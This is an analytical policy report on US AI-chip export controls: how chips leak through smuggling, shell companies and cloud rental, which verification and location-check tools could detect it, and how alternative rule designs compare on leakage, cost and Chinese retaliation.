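There is no well-documented case of a developer moving a training run to avoid AI regulation. Cheap power, investment and the chip controls are enough to explain the large clusters built in the Gulf and South-East Asia. One would expect developers not to move training runs under laws that cover any model offered in a market, wherever it was trained, because moving would not remove the duties. The lack of moves could also be expected because the laws are light and new. The Commission has been able to issue fines only since August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

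## Detecting leakage and enforcing the rule

BIS knows a good deal about a chip's first sale abroad and much less about what happens afterwards. Licence applications and export filings list the buyer and quantity but don't show where the chips are now. Smuggling and rental mostly happen after these records end. To detect them, a regulator has to compare two sets of figures that should agree and investigate when they don't.

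### Signs of leakage in each channel

| Channel | What to compare | Sign of leakage | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers and shell companies | Chips sold to a company and chips found at its sites | Missing chips, as at Megaspeed | Chips in storage or at another site |
| Transit countries | Chips imported and the power available in data centres | More chips than the country can run | Unfinished data centres, lawful re-exports |
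| Smuggling into China | Prices of restricted chips in China and elsewhere | The gap shrinks although legal supply has not grown | Weaker demand, better Chinese chips |
| Cloud rental and resale | Customers' size, age and length of stay | New companies with no clear business rent a lot, or large accounts open and close quickly | Start-ups, one-off projects |
| Offshore clusters | Each customer's share of a site | One customer reserves almost everything | An ordinary long-term contract |
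| Home-made chips | Chips sold and the output of domestic factories | More chips than the factories could make | Stockpiled parts, low estimates of output |

Outsiders can compare chip imports with power supply without anyone's permission. Suppose a country imports 200,000 AI chips in a year and each needs 1.5 kilowatts, as in xAI's Colossus. Running them all takes 300 megawatts. If the country's data centres have only 180 megawatts to spare, they can run at most 120,000 of the chips, so at least 80,000 are idle or somewhere else. The regulator should repeat the calculation six months later, because a gap caused by unfinished data centres will close when they open.

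Prices are harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that Chinese buyers couldn't easily get enough compute in other ways. If that premium falls while legal supply stays the same, smuggling has probably become easier. A rising premium could come from either better enforcement or growing demand.

Enough honest customers look unusual that most warnings will be false. Suppose 2% of a cloud provider's customers are fronts for someone else, and a screening test flags 90% of them along with 5% of honest customers. Of every 1,000 customers, the test flags 18 fronts and 49 honest customers, so only about 27% of the flags are correct. The provider therefore has good reason to ask a flagged customer for documents, but a flag alone is weak grounds for cutting one off.

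### Ten verification tools compared

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) has the most useful comparison of the available tools. It covers ten that BIS and companies could introduce within about a year, and rates how hard each would be to evade for state-backed buyers, companies using shell firms, and professional smugglers.

| Tool | Who would do the work | Effectiveness | What it misses |
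|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | BIS or accredited auditors | High | Chips that move between visits, staged equipment |
| Random requests to return chips | BIS or auditors choose, owners send | High | Chips that no registry lists |
| Location checks by response time | Chip makers, with owners or exporters running the checks | High | Chips in transit or switched off |
| Remote video inspections | BIS or auditors | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
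| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | BIS or auditors | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Enhanced customer checks | Exporters or auditors | Medium | Well-hidden owners, changes after the sale |
| Audits of those customer checks | Auditors | Medium | Customers whom the exporter never reports |
| Audits of cloud use | Cloud providers, with auditors | Medium | Customers who spread work over several providers |
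| Checks of export documents | Exporters, auditors or BIS | Low | Forged papers, later resale |
| Checks of a customer's line of business | Auditors | Low | Front companies with a plausible business |

All three tools with a high rating check where a chip is, and none of the checks on users or uses rated above medium. This is a problem for the US controls because a denied developer can use a rented chip even when the chip is where its owner said it would be.

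The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results. They also cover each tool separately, whereas Avellar and Grunewald recommend using several together, with cheap location checks running constantly and inspectors visiting when something looks wrong. The paper also predates the November rule, which has made audits of cloud use more urgent than the paper suggests.

Many of the tools rely on accredited auditors, but BIS has no accreditation system yet. An auditor paid by the exporter would also want to be hired again, so BIS would need to check some audits itself.

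### Finding out where chips are

An inspector has to know which chips should be at a site and check that the ones there are real. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that machines work and to look for altered labels. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key built in by its maker.

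Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a fraction d of a company's chips is missing and an inspector asks for n of them at random, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − (1 − d)^n

A small random sample will probably detect a large diversion. If 10% of chips are missing, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the chance is only 26%, and reaching 95% takes a sample of about 300. If the 50,000 chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed, out of 136,000, had left the company's sites, ten random checks would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

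Avellar and Grunewald suggest doing the same by post. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or trade office by an established courier. This should disrupt data centres very little. One American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year because of faults. But BIS would first need a registry of chips and their owners, including chips that foreign companies resell, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake. Meeting the deadline is also weaker evidence that a chip wasn't smuggled if the owner is within a few hours' flight of China, because the chip could be flown back in time.

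Location checks based on response time run continuously. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

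An owner can slow a chip's replies, which makes its position less certain, but can't make them arrive sooner than that minimum time. The check is weaker if the operator sets a loose limit. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, so an operator might accept 30 milliseconds from a chip in Malaysia, and a chip in Shenzhen with a fast enough private line could then reply within the limit. A strict limit requires servers close to the data centres. The system also fails if someone takes over one of the servers or extracts a chip's secret key.

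The cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate it at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. But Nvidia describes its software as opt-in, so smugglers would not use it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It is one of three chip bills that Congress may add to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced that plan in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

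Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval supporters needed, and leaders expected to publish the defence bill within days. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so as of 4 December.

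The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require chips to report their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department can choose among roughly four options, including location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Company attestations are another option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the department required only attestations, a company that had resold its chips could falsely declare that it still had them.

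Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them. The criticism is sound, and the sampling calculation above holds only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspector will ask for.

The industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026 SIA called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, though its work on location software makes his account credible. On 30 November the company announced larger export-control programmes, shortly before Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export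 control and national security programs*).

Timing may matter more than feasibility. The committee's text covers exports, re-exports and transfers of chips, so it seems to leave out chips already installed abroad unless they change hands. If the Act became law this December and Commerce used the whole year, the duty would start after Nvidia had shipped most of its 2026 output. A software update could add location checks to older chips, but only if their owners installed it.

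### Finding out who uses them

Banks have to identify their customers (the "know your customer" rule). The Biden administration proposed a similar rule for cloud providers in January 2024. ChinaTalk was still calling for such a rule in 2026, and also wanted Nvidia to tell the government who uses the chips at non-American cloud companies in Southeast Asia.

The November 2026 rule fills part of this gap by requiring due diligence from data centres, foundries and chip exporters, but due diligence doesn't by itself oblige them to report what they find. A data centre that supplies Chinese companies with less than 12 million TPP doesn't need a licence, so BIS may never hear of those customers.

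Exporters usually check a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and accounts. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the ultimate owners and their shares, the directors, the addresses where the chips will run and the intended use. Commercial software can compare these details with sanctions lists and company records, but its accuracy depends on the quality of its data. A check made before a sale also can't detect a change of control a year later.

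Liability depends largely on what a seller knew, so companies also have a reason not to investigate their customers closely. BIS guidance forbids them to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. Auditors could check an exporter's shipment records for large buyers that have no customer file.

Cloud providers can measure use much better than exporters can. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which providers would calculate each customer's total operations from billing records twice a year, much as the EU has developers calculate training compute. Because the November threshold concerns capacity, the reports would also need to include the most chips each customer held at once. Reporting twice a year may be too infrequent for the regulator to learn of a one-month rental while it is still running.

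To catch customers who split their rentals between providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as U.S. banks can do when they suspect fraud. A regulator could instead collect the information and add up each customer's rentals without showing any provider its rivals' customers.

Foundries must send BIS quarterly reports on some of the chip designers they serve. Law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that this duty comes with extra checks on designers that BIS has authorised but not yet fully approved. The reports could help expose a designer that orders far more chips than its business needs, but they can't show where the chips go after the designer receives them.

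#### Sharing records between governments

Some of the missing evidence is already in another country's records. American exporters file shipment details electronically, but the US government does not publish them. Malaysia and Singapore keep their own import and re-export records, but Singapore's alone were not enough in the Megaspeed inquiry.

Customs authorities could exchange the serial numbers of AI chips automatically, as tax authorities exchange account data under the Common Reporting Standard. If the United States recorded 10,000 chips going to Malaysia, and Malaysia recorded 10,000 arriving and 6,000 leaving for Indonesia, Indonesian officials would know to look for 6,000. The exchange would miss chips that smugglers never declare, but a recorded export with no matching arrival would give investigators a lead.

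### Why track chips and not data centres

A regulator could instead look for large data centres with satellite images and electricity data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for concentrating on the chips, for four reasons:

- Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so many small data centres could act as one large one.
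- A data centre that someone wants to hide may be difficult to find.
- Chips are closer to the activity that the regulator cares about, since a building can hold any kind of computer.
- Few companies make advanced chips, so officials can follow them from the factory.

The argument is strongest for new chips, because a regulator would first have to find out who has the 20 million H100e that companies had bought by the end of 2025. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect monitoring chips to be more reliable.

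### Verifying an agreement between states

A treaty limiting the size of training runs needs stronger verification than export controls do, because the parties would be checking each other and a government trying to cheat would have far more resources than a smuggler. But a treaty member can agree to let inspectors in, which China has no reason to do for American export controls.

Scher and Thiergart describe three steps. The parties first locate the chips, through declarations, inspections and cameras that show whether any chips leave. They then rule out facilities that could not support a large training run. Finally, each remaining data centre accounts for its chips' time, and inspectors check that the unexplained time is too little for a forbidden run.

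Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. Training at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million H100-hours. If inspectors can verify the use of 10 million chip-hours, the other 4.4 million are not enough for such a run. But a run could continue for several months, and after two months the unverified total would be 8.8 million, which is enough. To rule out a run over a whole year, the inspectors would have to verify about 97% of all chip-hours. At the proposed treaty limit of 10^24 operations, they would have to verify 99.7%.

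Reaching those percentages is the hard part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, but no such computers exist yet. Another method is to restrict connections between chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external links could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in training a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this is feasible with small changes to existing technology. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work well.

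Most of the techniques they reviewed in November 2024 needed years of development. Even so, they consider many agreements verifiable, because physical access can often replace the missing technology.

Leakage from today's export controls would make a treaty harder to verify. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e. If 5% of that were in one undeclared cluster and performed like H100s, the cluster could reach 10^25 operations in about a week. China's first declaration under a treaty would have to include smuggled chips that their owners have good reason to hide.

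### Whether BIS has the capacity

The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. The Senate's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That money has to cover all US export controls on goods with civilian and military uses, not just AI chips. The servers in the Supermicro indictment alone were worth six times as much. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency's technology as outdated and think even the full request would leave it short of resources.

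Inspections need not take up much of the budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of two can visit 20 sites a year, including travel and reports, and that each inspector costs $300,000 in salary and expenses. Visiting each of the 775 foreign data-centre projects in Richardson and colleagues' catalogue once a year would then take 78 inspectors and cost about $23 million, or 6% of the Senate's figure. The catalogue includes some projects that are only plans and omits the warehouses and resellers where chips may also go missing. Training the inspectors and getting foreign governments to admit them would probably be harder than paying them.

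BIS can also rely on deterrence. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties have been rising while government training and outreach have slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) also describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Higher penalties and less outreach suit the November rule poorly, because it relies on the judgement of thousands of companies, many of them abroad and new to export law.

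The size of the fine also matters less than the chance of paying it. At the prices Epoch AI reports, a smuggler makes up to 50–100% of the manufacturer's price on each chip, before costs. If investigators catch a quarter of smugglers, as Epoch AI assumes, a fine must be two to four times the manufacturer's price to cancel the expected profit. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 set the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, which only just reaches that range. Prison sentences add to the deterrent, but fining a shell company with no assets does not. Catching half of smugglers instead of a quarter would halve the fine needed.

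### What host countries gain and risk

Countries that host data centres get investment, construction work and tax revenue from them, whoever the customers are. Enforcing an American rule brings them little benefit and may annoy China. A lenient country may gain the business that stricter countries lose, as happened with the tax havens that signed few treaties.

The November rule tries to change this calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists possible consequences:

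- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips going there;
- a lower status in the US export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

These measures would be serious for a country that wants to keep building data centres. They would matter less to one that already has all the chips it needs, though import restrictions could still hurt its other industries. The threat is also vague, because BIS says only that Commerce will "consider" the measures and doesn't define tolerating evasion. A government can't easily tell whether it must inspect data centres, share customs records or merely avoid obstructing American investigators. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule after trade talks with China also gives governments some reason to hope Washington will bargain.

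Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). A clearer offer might work better than the threat. BIS could publish the conditions for removing a country from the list of five, such as sharing re-export records and admitting inspectors at short notice. Malaysia or Thailand could then weigh removal from the list against the business it would lose by enforcing the rule.

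### A review routine

A regulator can decide in advance which figures it will publish and which results will make it act. Otherwise, people will argue over whether each new figure is high enough to act on. The cut-offs below are starting points based on judgement.

| Figure to publish | How often | Result that should trigger a change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese-headquartered companies rent, by country, in H100e | Every quarter | Uncovered channels gain more than a quarter of what covered ones lose, two quarters running: extend the licence requirement to them |
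| Part of that compute rented by customers below the 12 million TPP threshold | Every quarter | More than a fifth of the total: count everything a customer rents, from all providers |
| Share of randomly chosen chips that owners can't produce, by country | Every six months | More than 5%: inspect more sites. More than 5% again: require licences for that country |
| Chips imported compared with data-centre power, by country | Every six months | A gap above 20% that is still there six months later: inspect, then require licences |
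| Price premium for restricted chips in China | Every month | The premium halves without more licensed sales: investigate smuggling routes |

The gains and losses in the first row have to be measured against a baseline, or ordinary growth in the cloud market would trigger wider coverage. Waiting two quarters reduces the risk of reacting to a burst of stockpiling. The 25% cut-off is below the one-third leakage in the British bank study.

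The first two rows require a new reporting duty, because BIS currently can't see rentals that don't need a licence. It could make reporting a condition of future chip exports to foreign providers, and could rely on the Remote Access Security Act for American ones if Congress passes it. Published totals by country wouldn't name any customers, and the regulator could keep site-level results confidential so that smugglers don't learn which sites it has checked.

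The routine should also allow BIS to narrow a rule. If a country on the list of five passed both chip tests for two years, BIS could drop the licence requirement for that country and move the inspectors elsewhere.

Providers keep billing records, so the first report could cover the period since January 2026. The baseline could then come from rentals made before Chinese companies began to expect the rule, not from the rush to reserve capacity in early November.

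## Comparing designs by leakage and cost

A regulator who knows where a rule leaks still has to decide which gaps are worth closing, because every extension of coverage costs somebody something. Six designs for a denial rule aimed at companies headquartered in China illustrate the choice:

- Chip shipments alone: exporters need a licence only to send chips to China.
- Ultimate-parent test: exporters also need one to supply Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere. The US rules worked this way from November 2023 to November 2026.
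- Remote access: the rule also covers large rentals from foreign data centres, as the US rules now do.
- Worldwide caps: the ultimate-parent test stays and each country gets a limited number of chips, but data centres may rent those chips to anyone.
- Licensed sales: the remote access design stays, but Chinese buyers may legally buy a limited quantity of weaker chips, which gives them less reason to evade the rule.
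- Common rule: every country that supplies chips or hosts data centres applies the parent and remote access tests, including to its own clouds, and shares its customs records.

### What each design would leak

The leakage rates below use the earlier formula, L = K/(K + ε), with a demand elasticity ε of 0.6. K is the sum of k over the open channels, where k is a channel's response to a 1% price rise.

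| Channel | k |
|---|---|
| Purchases by overseas subsidiaries | 0.20 |
| Large rentals from foreign data centres | 0.30 |
| Other rentals (small, exempt or inside the United States) | 0.10 |
| Smuggling | 0.15 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.15 |

The last four values add up to 0.70, which gives 54% leakage. They are chosen to match the worked estimate for the end of 2025, which came to 55% when half of the Chinese-made chips counted as leakage. The value for overseas subsidiaries is a guess, because nobody has measured how much they bought before the ultimate-parent test. The split between large and other rentals is also a guess.

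Two of the designs need further assumptions. The first is that worldwide caps cut large foreign rentals from 0.30 to 0.10 and smuggling from 0.15 to 0.10, because there are fewer chips abroad to rent or divert. The second is that the common rule stops large rentals completely and cuts other rentals and smuggling to 0.05 each.

| Design | Channels left open | K | Leakage | Compute denied per million H100e blocked |
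|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments alone | All five | 0.90 | 60% | 400,000 |
| Ultimate-parent test | All rentals, smuggling, Chinese-made chips | 0.70 | 54% | 460,000 |
| Remote access | Other rentals, smuggling, Chinese-made chips | 0.40 | 40% | 600,000 |
| Worldwide caps | Rentals within the caps, other rentals, some smuggling, Chinese-made chips | 0.45 | 43% | 570,000 |
| Licensed sales | As for remote access | 0.40 | 40% | 420,000 |
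| Common rule | Some other rentals and smuggling, Chinese-made chips | 0.25 | 29% | 710,000 |

The row for licensed sales assumes that the regulator allows 300,000 of every million H100e it would otherwise block. That leaves 700,000 H100e blocked, and 40% of those, or 280,000, leak. The leakage rate is the same as without licensing, but leaked compute falls by 120,000 H100e. Buyers gain 300,000 legal H100e and lose 120,000 leaked ones, so they end up with 180,000 more.

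In general, each licensed H100e replaces L of a leaked one and adds 1 − L to the buyers' total. Licensing therefore adds least when the rest of the rule leaks badly. With rental open and leakage at 54%, the same 300,000 licensed H100e would add only about 140,000 to the total. If a government closes the rental gap, each licensed H100e adds more.

### Ranking the coverage choices

| Coverage choice | Leakage before | Leakage after | Points removed |
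|---|---|---|---|
| Cover large foreign rentals | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| Turn the remote access design into a common rule | 40% | 29% | 11 |
| Add worldwide caps to the ultimate-parent test | 54% | 43% | 11 |
| Add the ultimate-parent test to shipment controls | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| License weaker chips | 40% | 40% | 0 |

These figures depend on the order in which a regulator closes gaps. The ultimate-parent test cuts leakage by 6 points if it comes first but by 10 if the rule already covers large rentals, because buyers then have fewer other channels to turn to. A regulator who judges each extension by its immediate effect will undervalue the early ones.

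Changing the demand elasticity (ε) alters every leakage rate but not the ranking of the designs. When ε is 0.3, leakage ranges from 75% for shipment controls alone to 45% for the common rule. When ε is 1.2, it ranges from 43% to 17%.

Other inputs do change the ranking:

- If large rentals have a k of 0.10 instead of 0.30, the ultimate-parent test removes 8 points, caps remove 6 and covering remote access removes 5. Rental this small is possible, since the demand-side check on ChinaTalk's estimate was consistent with almost none.
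- If closing rental leads smugglers to expand, so that their k rises from 0.15 to 0.35, covering remote access removes only 4 points. Caps then do better, because they limit the chips that smugglers can divert.
- If the largest cloud companies are exempt from the caps, as companies with universal approval would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, large rentals might fall only to 0.25. Caps then remove 4 points instead of 11.
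- If overseas subsidiaries have a k above about 0.55, the ultimate-parent test removes more than any other choice.

### Enforcement and who pays

| Design | Main enforcement work | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments alone | Checking first sales and customs records | Chip makers that lose Chinese customers |
| Ultimate-parent test | Tracing the owners of foreign buyers | Exporters, and Chinese-owned companies abroad |
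| Remote access | Identifying data centres' customers | Cloud companies and the countries that host them |
| Worldwide caps | Counting chips and reviewing licences in almost every country | Foreign buyers, most of whom pose no risk |
| Licensed sales | Testing chips, checking buyers and their remote users | Chinese buyers and chip makers |
| Common rule | Inspecting sites and sharing records in every member country | Member governments and their cloud companies |

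The burden grows roughly in line with the leakage removed, but it also shifts from officials to companies. Tan notes that the US Government Accountability Office has found BIS already stretched by its work on hardware exports, so cloud providers would do most of the vetting under a remote access rule, and their customers would eventually pay through higher prices. Caps are the exception, because counting chips is simpler than tracing users, but they need the most licences.

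A common rule has the lowest leakage but is the hardest to achieve, because it would require countries such as Malaysia to turn away paying customers for the sake of a US policy. None of the leakage figures accounts for members that sign up and then enforce the rule weakly, as some tax havens did.

### Licensed sales: the H200 rule

The January 2026 rule on the H200 is the main test of licensed sales. It allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, so a chip with a TPP nearly a third higher could qualify, but only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

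The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
- The chips must not go to military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.
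- The exporter must list intended cloud users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.
- Cloud providers and their customers must not pass model weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
- The total TPP sent to China must not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product since it went on sale.

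Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a cloud customer from publishing a model trained on the chips, although Chinese developers often publish their models. The volume cap counts only the same product, so it will stop growing once American customers move to newer chips.

BIS expected the rule to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year. That is 17 minutes per application, which can't include gathering customer records from a Chinese cloud company or testing the chips. The government's review may also be lighter than the conditions suggest. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

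#### What Nvidia shipped

The United States approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first arrived in August. The US reportedly allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

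Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives the only sales figure, $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. At the manufacturer's prices implied by the smuggling cases, that is between 96,000 and 157,000 H200s. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips and gave no reason. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast.

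Beijing's import limits, rather than the American volume cap, seem to have held sales back. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, about 600,000 H200s were stockpiled in Hong Kong in early November, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of sales. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sold or the figure is too high.

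If 600,000 H200s entered the mainland, the formula implies that leaked compute would fall by about 240,000 H100e and that Chinese companies would gain about 360,000 H100e overall. By the end of October, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Licensing had not reduced the reward for smuggling, but too few licensed chips had arrived to test the design or the formula's prediction.

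Weaker chips that need no licence may matter more. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth more than $35 billion at list price. If each card were as fast as an H20, 3 million would add about 450,000 H100e, nearly as much as all the legal purchases in ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025. Comparisons of designs should therefore include sales below the performance limits as well as licensed sales.

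### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Tan reports the argument that cloud controls, like earlier export controls, could lead Beijing to speed up its effort to make all its own chips. The controls can do this by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who can no longer get American chips and by giving the government a reason to spend more.

Extra customers make little difference while factories can't meet existing demand. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would produce only about 11 million H100e. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible.

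The limits on Huawei come mainly from controls on chipmaking machines and memory, not on finished AI chips, so a government could keep the machine controls whatever it decided about rental. Chinese chipmakers would also have kept a protected market even if Washington had licensed every sale, because Beijing limited imports. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to run models on Chinese processors.

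The argument is stronger for software. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI writes that Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run for DeepSeek's R2 model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Controls push more work onto Huawei's chips, which exposes faults and gives its engineers a chance to fix them. Over time, this could make the chips a better substitute for Nvidia's, even if production doesn't rise.

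The effect could also grow after 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. If the k for Chinese-made chips tripled to 0.45, leakage would rise to 67% for shipment controls alone and 48% for the common rule. The designs would keep their order, but the gap between the weakest and the strongest would narrow from 31 points to 19. The controls would become less effective over time, whatever caused the growth in Chinese output.

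### Host countries and Chinese suppliers

Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia might respond to American paperwork requirements by buying Chinese chips. Tan expects the region's market for rented data-centre space to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If those operators bought Chinese chips, the United States would lose sales and perhaps its influence over technical standards.

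For now, Chinese companies have few chips to sell them, and Tan concedes that the shortage of chips for export is severe. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire found no evidence of any Chinese-owned and operated data centre abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. McGuire wrote after the Trump administration announced the H200 policy in December 2025, and plans may have changed since.

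The risk depends on how much a rule restricts honest buyers. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most countries would have been allocated about 50,000 H100s. Huawei's forecast output for 2028 would fill the allocations of 20 such countries, so even a small Chinese export programme could have looked attractive to a government that had used up its share. Morrison Foerster notes that the US government abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and from partners and allies. By contrast, a remote access rule lets a Malaysian hospital or bank rent as much compute as it likes, although Malaysian companies now need a licence to buy chips.

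Huawei could have chips to spare by 2030. A regulator could prepare by making licences quick and predictable for buyers with no Chinese customers, since those are the buyers Chinese suppliers would try to win.

### Retaliation over rare earths

Manufacturers use rare earth metals in strong magnets, and Tan puts China's share of world magnet production at 93%. On 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced new controls on rare earths. CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* calls these controls the strictest to date.

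The Chinese measure copied the American one in part by refusing exports to affiliates in which a listed company held 50% or more. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes this as apparently a direct response. The timing and wording are good evidence of a link, but they don't show how much of the retaliation the Affiliates Rule caused. Tan notes that large American tariffs also contributed.

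Both governments then suspended some measures for a year. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China Moves to Implement Commitments Under Trade Deal with U.S.* The law firm Pillsbury gives 9 November as the end of the American suspension. It adds that China did not change the licence requirements it had imposed on some rare earths in April 2025.

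Some retaliation has been narrower. In June 2026, after Washington widened a military blacklist, China barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American organisations. The ten included the rare-earth miners MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Caixin's *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to 10 U.S. Entities* (2026).

China first responded to the remote access rule with threats. On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but neither ministry named a specific measure.

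American carmakers, weapons makers and other magnet users would bear the cost of new rare-earth controls, and most of them have no stake in AI chips. The agency that writes a compute rule may give this cost too little weight because it doesn't bear it. A common rule would spread the risk among several governments, but it would also give China more countries to pressure.

### Lost revenue and lost sight of Chinese developers

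While chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace much of the revenue it loses in China, because other customers will buy the chips that China does not. Its loss is closer to the difference between what Chinese and other customers would pay than to the full value of the sale. If the shortage ended, the loss would be larger.

Closing the rental gap would mainly affect cloud companies. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100e. At the price in Tencent's contract in Japan, $32,000 per H100e, these rentals would be worth about $33 billion over the life of the contracts, or $6.6 billion a year if they lasted five years. Other customers could take over some of this capacity, but operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, which suggests that some expect difficulty replacing those tenants. Tan writes that American cloud companies are investing more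 than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, so they would bear part of the loss.

Tan points out that American intelligence agencies could also lose information, because a Chinese developer who moves from an American cloud provider to Huawei chips in China is harder for them to watch.

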